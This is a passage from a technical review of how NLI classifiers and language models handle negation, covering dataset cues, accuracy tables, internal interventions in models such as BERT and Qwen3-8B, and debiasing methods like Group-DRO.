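A model can also do well on the standard datasets while making little use of negation. Using a negation detector, Hossain and colleagues found negations in 1.2% of sentences in SNLI, 7.2% in RTE and 22.6% in MultiNLI, compared with between 9% and 30% in several collections of general English. They then read 100 pairs with a negation from each of these three NLI benchmarks and judged that removing it would not change the label in 48% of the SNLI pairs, 52% of the MultiNLI pairs and 76% of the RTE pairs. In one MultiNLI pair, both sentences say that a broadcaster insists it is not commercial, so the label stays the same if "not" is removed from both.

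Their counts suggest another shortcut. When the words that a negation applies to had a counterpart in the other sentence, that counterpart was also negated in 67% of MultiNLI's entailment pairs but in under 3% of its contradictions. A model could therefore label many of these pairs correctly by checking whether one sentence or both contain a negation, without working out what each negation applies to.

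These shortcuts are less useful on the 500 pairs taken from each benchmark and rewritten with "not" on the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) breaks down the scores of models with ordinary training by the position of the negation. The models are BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, so these are not scores for current systems. The last row for each dataset shows what a model would score by always giving the most common label in that column.

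| Training data | Model | Original development set | Hypothesis negated | Premise negated | Both negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT-base | 89.9% | 58.8% | 32.6% | 41.8% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 69.4% | 51.4% | 47.2% |
| SNLI | (most common label) | about 33% | 41.0% | 62.0% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-base | 84.5% | 65.6% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
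| MultiNLI | (most common label) | about 35% | 47.6% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

On SNLI, always answering "neutral" would have beaten both models by a wide margin when the negation was in the premise or in both sentences.

The models did best when the negation was only in the hypothesis, which is where the trigger attack puts its word. They scored much higher than the 41% they would have got by always answering "contradiction", so they must have used more than the presence of "not". This result slightly overstates how well they handle negation, since on SNLI this is also the condition where "contradiction" is most often correct.

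Models trained on MultiNLI, where negation is far more common than in SNLI, score better in nearly every column. SNLI may contain too little negation for models to learn from, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Wrong labels may account for some of the shortfall. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) prints several of the new RTE pairs and notes that one has the wrong official label. A few wrong labels would not explain a drop from 90% to 33%, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model that fails here overreacts to "not" or overlooks it.

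### Flowers, plants and the inside of BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested negation together with entailment between words. Flowers are plants, so "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants", while the reverse is neutral. Adding "not" to both sentences swaps the two labels, because children who are not holding plants cannot be holding flowers, but those without flowers may be holding another plant.

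The MoNLI dataset has 2,678 pairs of this kind, 1,202 of them with "not". Its sentences come from SNLI, and its replacement words all occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain a failure.

BERT, trained on SNLI alone, scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it. Guessing between the two possible labels would give 50%. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT treated the negated pairs as if "not" were absent. They trace this to SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, with about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference, so the shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. The MultiNLI examples may not have required the model to reverse anything.

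They then trained BERT further on some of the negated pairs and tested it on pairs with different words. The training pairs involved people, food, instruments and so on, while the test pairs involved dogs, buildings and balls. Accuracy rose to 90.0%, and BERT's SNLI score fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. BERT had never seen a dog-and-poodle pair with its answer reversed, so it must have learned something general rather than memorised the answers word by word.

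To see what, they looked inside the retrained network. A simple procedure solves every MoNLI pair:

1. Find the relation between the two swapped words (specific to general, or general to specific).
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse it.
3. Give the resulting label.

If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should hold the result of step 1, and changing that vector should change the output in a predictable way. For example, the correct label for a negated pair that goes from "trees" to "elms" is entailment. While BERT processes this pair, an experimenter can replace one internal vector with the vector from the same place in a pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs". If that vector holds the relation between the words, BERT should now output "neutral", since the relation is reversed and "not" is still there. If the replacement comes from another general-to-specific pair, the output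 should stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues tried this at 36 places in the network. They then ran about 7 million exchanges, one for every combination of two examples, at the most promising place, which was the third layer at the swapped word in the hypothesis. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every exchange had the effect that the procedure predicts. If the effects were random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one in a hundred million.

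This is much better evidence of computation than a test score, because it shows that a particular internal quantity causes the answer. But the largest group is under 4% of MoNLI and includes only 13 of its 69 specific terms. Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT "partially embeds" the procedure, and they add that a better search might find larger groups. They also analyzed the retrained network, so the result is evidence of what BERT can learn but not of how the ordinary SNLI classifier, which scored 2.2%, handles negation.

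Step 2 checks only whether "not" is present, so a model could score perfectly on MoNLI by reversing its answer whenever the word appears, without identifying which part of the sentence it applies to.

### One negation or two

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) closed that gap by turning each negated MoNLI pair into a set of six, with up to two negations that may or may not apply to the swapped word. The table shows slightly shortened premises from one set. Each hypothesis is its premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse".

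The scores are for DeBERTa, a successor of BERT. They cover the released model, which was trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and a third NLI dataset, and versions trained further on MoNLI or on the pairs written by Hossain and colleagues.

| Premise | Correct label | As released | After MoNLI | After the Hossain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | neutral | 82.0% | 96.2% | 91.3% |
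| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | neutral | 86.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | neutral | 81.5% | 99.5% | 83.0% |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | neutral | 91.0% | 8.9% | 70.4% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | entailment | 5.0% | 100.0% | 37.0% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | entailment | 5.0% | 100.0% | 29.0% |

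As released, DeBERTa did well where ignoring the negations still gives the right answer and failed almost completely where exactly one of them matters. It therefore ignored the word "not". If it had answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared, it would have failed the second and third rows as well.

MoNLI training fixed the last two rows but ruined the fourth. The retrained model had learned more than to flip its answer whenever "not" appeared, since it mostly kept the answer the same when "not" applied to something else. But it still reversed the relation when two negations should have cancelled out, probably because no MoNLI example contains two negations. When She and colleagues added their own training sets, DeBERTa scored 100% in all six rows, again on words it had not seen in training. That is impressive, but the test sentences follow the same six patterns as the training sentences,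 most of the negations are "not", and no pair is a contradiction.

These scores are three years old, but *AtomEval* still uses the same released DeBERTa model to decide whether a rewritten claim preserves the original. Suppose the original claim is that the cowboy did not fall off a horse, and an attacker weakens it to "did not fall off a racehorse". The rewrite does not imply the original, but a model that ignored "not" would accept it, because falling off a racehorse implies falling off a horse.

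Overlooking "not" seems the opposite of letting "nobody" override everything else in the pair, as older SNLI models did, but the training data plausibly explains both. "Nobody" in an SNLI hypothesis nearly always goes with contradiction, so a model that reacts to the word alone is usually right. Negations shared by both sentences are rare in SNLI and can often be ignored in MultiNLI, so a model that overlooks them loses almost no accuracy. Training on either dataset therefore does little to teach a model what a negation applies to.

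### Telling a cue from a computation

A good diagnosis has to separate at least three simple rules from real negation:

- **Cue:** answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word.
- **Overlook:** delete every negation and label what is left.
- **Swap once:** delete every negation, label what is left, and swap entailment and contradiction if there was any negation at all.

The invented pairs below do this. The premise is "The woman is holding a rose" unless the table gives another. E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a dash means the rule gives no answer.

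| Test | Hypothesis | Correct | Cue | Overlook | Swap once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | The woman is holding a flower | E | – | E | E |
| Plain negation | The woman is not holding a flower | C | C | E | C |
| Harmless negation | The woman is holding a flower and false is not true | E | C | E | C |
| Double negation | It is not the case that the woman is not holding a flower | E | C | E | C |
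| Negated neutral | The woman is not tall | N | C | N | N |
| Negated contradiction | The woman's hands are not empty | E | C | C | E |
| Negated premise ("The woman is not holding a flower") | The woman is holding a rose | C | – | N | N |
| Both negated (same premise) | The woman is not holding a rose | E | C | N | N |

To run the test:

1. Confirm that the model gets the starting pair right, and the affirmative versions of the other hypotheses too ("the woman is tall", "the woman's hands are empty"). If it doesn't know that roses are flowers, its later errors say nothing about negation.
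2. Give every harmless negation a control of the same kind without "not", such as "and true is true", and count only the difference between the two.
3. Match each negated hypothesis with one that means much the same and has no negation word. "The woman has something in her hands" is a partner for "The woman's hands are not empty". A model that gets the partner right and the negated version wrong has trouble with the negation, while one that misses both probably lacks the knowledge.
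4. Record which label the model chose, as well as whether it was right. When both sentences are negated, for example, all three rules give a wrong answer, but the cue gives "contradiction" and the other two give "neutral".
5. Count a set as passed only if all eight answers are right. Overlooking negation gets four of the eight, and so does swapping once, so an average can make either rule look like partial understanding.
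6. Repeat with other nouns, other sentence patterns and other negation words, including "nobody" and "never" in grammatical positions, and keep some of each out of any training data.

A model that passes may have memorized the eight patterns. To check, an experimenter can exchange internal vectors between a sentence with one negation and a sentence with two, and see whether the answer changes as it should. She and her colleagues did not run this kind of experiment, but they wrote two short programs to serve as targets for it, both of which solve all six of their patterns. One program counts the negations that apply to the swapped word, and the other checks each negation separately.

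## Whether prompted language models rely on the same cue

The classifiers that are more likely to predict contradiction when a sentence contains "nobody" were trained on thousands of examples in which the word nearly always appeared with that label. A general-purpose language model can do the same task from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on SNLI, MultiNLI or FEVER. It may still rely on the same cue, either because its training text included copies of these datasets or because negation often signals disagreement in ordinary writing too.

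### Deleting words instead of adding them

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted eight language models with MultiNLI pairs from which they had deleted every word of one class, such as nouns. Without the nouns, a reader can often only guess the label, so a model that still gets it right is probably using cues in the remaining words. For comparison, they did the same with ANLI (Adversarial NLI), which has fewer such cues because its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

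They measured the share of a model's above-chance performance that survives the deletion:

*R* = 100 · ( *s*′ − *c* ) / ( *s* − *c* )

Here *s* is the model's accuracy on the full pairs, *s*′ is its accuracy after the deletion, and *c* is chance accuracy, which is 33.3% for three labels. Deleting the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy from 90.8% to 73.3%, so it kept 40.0 of its 57.5 percentage points above chance, or 70%.

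Damaged input also makes language models favour one label. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all pairs from its score on each pair, then chose the label with the highest result. They did this wherever a model's label scores were available, and it raised DeepSeek's *R* from 22% to 49%.

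With nouns removed, every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept the most on MultiNLI, at 72%, and the best prompted model kept 70%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had a smaller gap between the datasets, keeping 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 pairs from each.

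The table gives the range of *R* for the four models with public weights.

| Words deleted | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 47–70% | 14–29% |
| Adverbs | 73–77% | 82–84% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 30–38% | 8–23% |
| Everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives | 46–55% | 18–34% |
| Everything except nouns, verbs and adverbs | 49–59% | 9–28% |
| The whole premise | 17–39% | 15–32% |

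Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the function words, including "not", "no" and "never", and lowers MultiNLI performance much more than removing nouns does. Adverbs, which include "not" and "never" in this experiment's tag set, seem to matter most. Adding them back to the nouns and verbs raised *R* by 19 to 24 points on MultiNLI but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI. Other adverbs, such as "always" and "only", may account for part of that difference.

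Removing the nouns from pairs and keeping the function words is a stronger test of whether a model uses "not" as a shortcut than deleting "not", because the word remains but most of the statement it denies is gone. A drop in accuracy after deleting "not" doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, since the correct label often depends on that word.

### Cues or memory

Another possible explanation is that the models have seen MultiNLI before and recognise the damaged pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this by searching the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the datasets. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises there, but 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, the dataset on which the models' performance drops more. The drop was also not consistently smaller for pairs whose premise appeared in the training text.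 Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrased copies.

They then split the MultiNLI pairs by whether a simple hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the pairs this classifier got right than on the rest when the nouns were missing, and 18.1 points less when the premise was missing. When only nouns and verbs remained, it lost more on the pairs the classifier got right, as the cue explanation predicts. The smaller OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, but the other five models did not show it consistently. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the pairs the classifier got right than on the rest.

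The best evidence against memorization as the explanation comes from 368 new items that no model could have seen. The premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. For most of these premises, two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses in two styles. The first style followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and 39% of its contradictions contained a negation word. The second ruled out the best-known cues, and none of its contradictions contained a negation word. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 items remained in the first style and 148 in the second. The other 52 items pair an early version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one.

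Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (62% to 74%) than on the MultiNLI-style ones (42% to 59%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this pattern to cues, since the sentences were new and memorization cannot explain it. Even Grok 4.7 did better with the cues. However, the cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most items were labeled by only one volunteer. None of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

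Negation is only one of the cues, since 61% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions contain no negation word. The models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items when the sentences were complete, so they can do the task without these cues. The experiment shows that the models use cues when they have little other information, but not that a negation word would override a readable premise.

### Adding a harmless negation

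Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested that more directly on models that are now old. They took 3,000 MultiNLI pairs and ended each hypothesis with a supposedly self-evident phrase containing a negation word, such as "and green is not red" or "and no square is a circle". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 53.1%. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often, whereas the six older classifiers that Naik and colleagues tested with a similar phrase had shifted towards "neutral".

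A partial control suggests that the negation mattered. When Yuan and colleagues added a phrase without negation, such as "red is red", five times to the end of the hypothesis, GPT-4 scored 71.2% and Gemini-Pro 62.4%. Irrelevant text therefore caused much of the drop, but a single phrase with a negation word lowered scores more than five copies of a phrase without one. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, with worked examples, raised its score on the negated set to 67.3%.

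Some of the labels in this test are questionable. One of the six phrases, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and not a logical truth, and another, "and nothing comes from nothing", is a claim some people would dispute. A premise about a Broadway show entails neither of them, so a strict reader could call some of the altered entailment pairs neutral. Some "neutral" answers would then be correct, but the additional "contradiction" answers would still be wrong.

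### A model that checks what the negation is about

The results so far would fit a model that has only learned to associate "not" with contradiction. Doan and colleagues (also November 2026) show that some models do considerably more than that in simple sentences. They propose that a model first checks whether the premise and the claim describe the same event, and compares their polarity only if they do:

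*r* = *m* · *p*₁ · *p*₂

The product of the premise's polarity, *p*₁, and the claim's, *p*₂, already gives the label when both sentences describe the same event. The new term, *m*, is 1 if the subject, verb and object all match and 0 otherwise. An *r* of 0 means the premise doesn't settle the claim. If there are several premises, the model adds their *r* values.

| Premise | Claim | *m* | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *r* | Answer |
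|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | false |
| John visited PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | true |
| John visited PlaceB | John did not visit PlaceA | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | unknown |

A model that answered "false" whenever the claim contained "not" would get the last two rows wrong. Doan and colleagues gave seven open models 42,000 prompts built on this plan. The first test used matching events, and the second used events that differed in at least one part. The third used three premises, only one of which matched the claim.

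| Model | Events match | Events differ | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

The first three models behaved as the formula predicts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to almost everything, which is right for half of the matching pairs. OLMo 3 and Granite did well on matching pairs but often answered "true" or "false" when the premise was about something else.

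The third test also shows that the models don't just count negations. Adding or removing "not" in the matching premise shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in another premise. For Phi-4 Mini, the shift was 15 times as large.

### Swapping parts of the model's internal state

Doan and colleagues intervened inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini to test whether the models get these answers by the proposed steps. As Geiger and colleagues had done with BERT, they copied values from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, but they overwrote only part of the internal vector. They chose that part using Distributed Alignment Search, which learns which 64 of the vector's several thousand directions make the swap work best on training examples and leaves the model unchanged.

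When the premise and claim in the first prompt match and are both affirmative, the answer is "true". If the swap brings in a polarity disagreement from the second prompt, the answer should become "false". But the directions might only record whether one of the sentences contains "did not". To test this, Doan and colleagues also used second prompts in which both sentences had changed polarity. The two sentences still agree with each other, so the answer should stay "true".

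They scored each set of directions by its worst result across such controls. For Qwen3-8B, swapping the agreement between the two polarities had the predicted effect 99.9% of the time, and swapping the match did so 90.7% of the time. The figures for Phi-4 Mini were 99.8% and 88.4%.

The next experiment combined the two swaps, starting from a pair whose events differ, so the answer is "unknown". Changing only the match or only the polarity agreement almost never made Qwen3-8B give the intended answer (2.8% at best). Changing both worked in 92.3% of cases when the target was "false" and 98.5% when it was "true". Qwen3-8B therefore combines the two pieces of information, much as the formula combines *m* and *p*₁ · *p*₂. Phi-4 Mini was less consistent, at 62.8% and 92.3%.

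However, the model does not seem to literally multiply. The swapped polarity information kept its meaning only if the events matched in both prompts or differed in both. When the events match, the polarity information also can't be distinguished from the decision between "true" and "false".

The same directions worked for "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to". Since "failed to" contains no negation word, the models were not just detecting "not". Natural sentences were harder. On the 155 sets of four MultiNLI pairs that follow the polarity pattern, Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly but got all four right in only 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%.

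The formula also doesn't cover the trigger word "nobody". If the premise is "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the subjects differ, so *m* is 0 and the formula gives "unknown", but the correct answer is "false". A model needs a further step to apply "no one" to John, and Doan and colleagues did not test for such a step.

### Answering as if the negation were absent

Language models also make the opposite mistake. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared each model's score for a correct ending with its score for an ending that would suit the sentence without "not". Accuracy was 91.8% to 96.5% on the affirmative sentences but 45.2% to 57.6% on the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. A typical failure was "An animal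 that cannot fly is a bird."

Yet adding the negation moved the models' scores in the right direction in over 95% of the sentence pairs. In an invented example, "bird" leads "dog" by six points after "An animal that can fly is a" and by two points after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The word "cannot" narrows the gap, but not enough to change the model's answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of these failures to attention in the later layers, which carries information from earlier words to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. From a certain layer onwards, they let the final position attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful content. Accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each model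 using the same sentences. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so these layers are not the only problem.

The models' middle layers do compute the meaning of the negated phrase. For "not gas", the attention output there favours the word "solid". Zhou and colleagues found a related effect in more than 80% of their examples. The later layers then push the answer back towards the affirmative one. Across OLMo 2's training checkpoints, accuracy on negated sentences falls sharply early on and then partly recovers. The tendency to give the affirmative answer therefore seems to come from ordinary text, where "fly" and "bird" often occur together, and not from labelled NLI pairs.

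Newer commercial models make a similar mistake when they answer questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) tested eight models by adding a negation to questions they had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer (here, "Madrid") 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time, although neither is its maker's strongest model.

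The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention component helps retrieve the original answer. Under negation, its attention to the relevant words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. In the failures, as in the sentence-completion experiment, the model responded to the negation but too weakly.

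A model may also repeat some answers because it treats "not" as a slip, just as a reader might skip the stray "nobody" in front of a hypothesis. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. The researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a question can meet both criteria and still be one that people are unlikely to ask.

Interpretation is a more obvious problem in yes-or-no questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another. They compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" with the same questions beginning "Is it not correct that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with "incorrect" and 17.5% with "not correct", and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%. These models usually answered the second form as if "not"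 were absent. But English speakers often use "Is it not correct that" to invite agreement, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, and "yes" is then a sensible reply to a true statement. The low scores may therefore reflect a different reading of the question.

### How one model can make both mistakes

The sentence-completion and question-answering experiments do not test NLI, and a model can do well on one kind of task and badly on another. Three open models appear in both Doan and colleagues' tests and the question-answering study. The last column covers that study's four text-only benchmarks.

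| Model | Polarity correct when events match | "Unknown" when events differ | Original answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 54.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 71.1% |

Gemma 3 12B compares the polarity of two short sentences almost perfectly when both are in the prompt, but it repeats more than half of its answers when a negation is added to a question. The first task only requires a comparison, while the second requires the model to reject a well-learned answer and find another.

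Llama 3.1 8B fails at both, but translation experiments show that it represents negation too. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that six open models, including this one, almost always preserved negation when translating. They also calculated the average difference between a model's internal vectors for negated and affirmative sentences. Adding this difference to Llama's vectors while it translated affirmative English sentences made 94.9% of the translations negative, and subtracting it while Llama translated negated sentences made 91.0% affirmative. Llama's failures elsewhere therefore probably come from how it uses information about negation.

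This suggests how overreacting to a negation word and ignoring it could have the same cause. A model's answer depends on its response to the negation and on how strongly the rest of the prompt favours each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a negation word always shifts the scores by three points. In a sentence about flying animals, "bird" starts five points ahead of "dog" and still wins by two, so the model seems to have ignored "cannot". In an NLI pair, "neutral" starts one point ahead of "contradiction" but loses by two, so the model seems to have overreacted. Both errors occur because the model hasn't adjusted the size of the shift to the rest of the text.

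The findings about confidence and about correct but insufficient shifts fit this explanation. But none of these experiments gave a model the same sentences in both kinds of task, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Larger models seem to handle negation better, but they don't seem to rely less on cues. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of that period were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. However, *Negation* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) found that size may help on entailment pairs that differ in negation. In the question-answering study, Gemma 3 repeated its original answer 61% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. But when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MultiNLI, the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% of their performance,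 so the larger model was just as able to exploit the remaining cues.

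## What happens when the cue is trained away

People who disagree about why a classifier answers "contradiction" to "nobody a man is outside" will also disagree about how to fix it. If "nobody" merely fooled the classifier, more training on such strings with their original labels should fix the problem. If the word changed the meaning, those labels are wrong, so the same training would teach errors, and the test needs fixing more than the model. If negation is necessary but not sufficient for the label, the classifier should keep using the word but learn when the premise overrides it, which requires examples that keep the word and change the premise.

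### Triggers with their old labels

Verma and Agarwal used the first repair, training ELECTRA-small further on 6,000 SNLI pairs, half of which contained triggers. Their full results cover all three labels.

| Original label | Plain, before | Attacked, before | Plain, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23% | 25.78% | 88.92% | 90.13% |
| Neutral | 86.70% | 25.76% | 84.81% | 87.53% |
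| Contradiction | 91.06% | 83.63% | 91.16% | 91.96% |

Measured against the old labels, the repair is nearly complete. But the training may have taught the model to ignore "nobody". For an entailment pair, the loss falls when the model answers "entailment" to a hypothesis that starts with "nobody", and the easiest way to do that is to ignore the word. The model could instead learn to ignore "nobody" when a complete sentence follows and use it when it is the subject. Hardly any of the training pairs favour this finer rule, since at SNLI's usual rate only about 13 of the 3,000 plain pairs would contain "nobody".

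Three invented pairs would show which rule the model has learned. The first premise is "A man is outside a shop". The table is based on the assumption that readers treat the stray "nobody" as a mistake.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Reacts to the word | Ignores the word | Skips it only when stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is outside a shop | Nobody a man is outside | entailment | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
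| A man is outside a shop | Nobody is outside | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| The street outside the shop is deserted | Nobody is outside | entailment | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |

Verma and Agarwal report results only for pairs like the first. Accuracy on plain pairs can't replace results on pairs like the other two, because "nobody" appears in only about 1.3% of SNLI's contradictions. In a sample of 1,000 contradictions, a model that got every "nobody" pair wrong would lose about 1.3 points, which is hard to tell from chance variation.

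The training may also have created a new cue. Verma and Agarwal list "nobody" and "no" as triggers against entailment pairs, "cats" and "cat" against neutral pairs, and "joyously" and "celebrating" against contradictions. If the 3,000 training pairs kept that arrangement, "nobody" at the front always marked an entailment pair, and the model could score well by learning that association. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers as uniformly distributed in the training set, which may mean that they spread each word over all three labels. But after the extra training, the model did slightly better with triggers than without them on every label, which would be unexpected if the triggers carried no information about the label, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Testing the model on neutral and contradiction pairs with "nobody" in front would show whether it had learned the new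 cue.

### A phrase that is harmless by construction

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced the method, more to diagnose a model's failures than to fix them. Researchers take a model that fails a special test set, train it a little further on examples from that set, and then measure it on both the special and the original test. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score moves, the weakness is probably in the model itself. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way.

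Liu and colleagues used a test set that Naik's group built by adding "and false is not true" to MultiNLI hypotheses. Training ESIM on a hundred such examples, under 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, closed over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on ordinary pairs and on the altered ones, while keeping its accuracy on ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that ESIM had failed on the phrase because the training data lacked examples like it, which was easy to fix. Further training barely helped with misspelled words.

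The old labels are still correct here because the phrase is always true. Whether they are still correct with "nobody" is disputed, so the same recovery in accuracy doesn't support the same diagnosis.

Even with safe labels, a model may learn only something narrow from the negation examples. They all end in the same five words, and a model can learn to disregard those words without learning what "not" applies to. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in their test of numerical reasoning. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but it had probably not learned arithmetic. In that test, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%.

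### Raising the worst group's score

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, changed the training objective without changing the sentences. They divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains negation. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

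Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Their method, Group-DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over *θ* of max over *g* of 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ in group *g* [ *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *ℓ* for the loss on one pair. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by the exponential of the step size times the group's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 1, which is much larger than normal, their weights become 0.31 and 0.69, so the next update gives most of the weight to the second group.

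| Training of BERT on MultiNLI | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group-DRO, 20 epochs | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, 3 epochs | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group-DRO, 3 epochs | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group-DRO made almost no difference over 20 epochs because by then BERT had memorised nearly every training pair, so no group had much loss left to reduce. Group-DRO worked only when training stopped early. In a separate comparison, showing the model each group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, against 66.4% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group, so the model fitted it at the expense of the others.

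They call negation a spurious attribute, and the benchmark is still used under that description. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls negation words a "confounding factor". Joshi and colleagues object to treating negation this way because they regard it as necessary for determining the label. Balancing the data should make accuracy equal with and without an irrelevant feature, but they don't expect that result for negation, because negation still affects the label after balancing.

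The objection applies more to the name than to the objective. Group-DRO trains a model to answer correctly in all six groups. This doesn't require the model to ignore negation, and a model that understood negation perfectly would meet the objective.

However, the groups are too coarse to show whether a model has done so. In many MultiNLI entailment pairs with a negation, both sentences contain it, so a model that overlooks negation can still get them right. The definition of negation covers only "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", so a hypothesis such as "The man is not outside" counts as having none. A gain of nearly 12 points in the worst group is a real improvement, but it could come either from weakening the model's response to those four words or from handling them better.

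### Less weight for pairs the cue can solve

Another family of methods uses a deliberately weak model to find the pairs that a cue can solve. In the standard version of product of experts, as Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, set it out, training combines the weak model's probabilities *p*_b with the main model's *p*_m:

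*p* = softmax( log *p*_b + log *p*_m )

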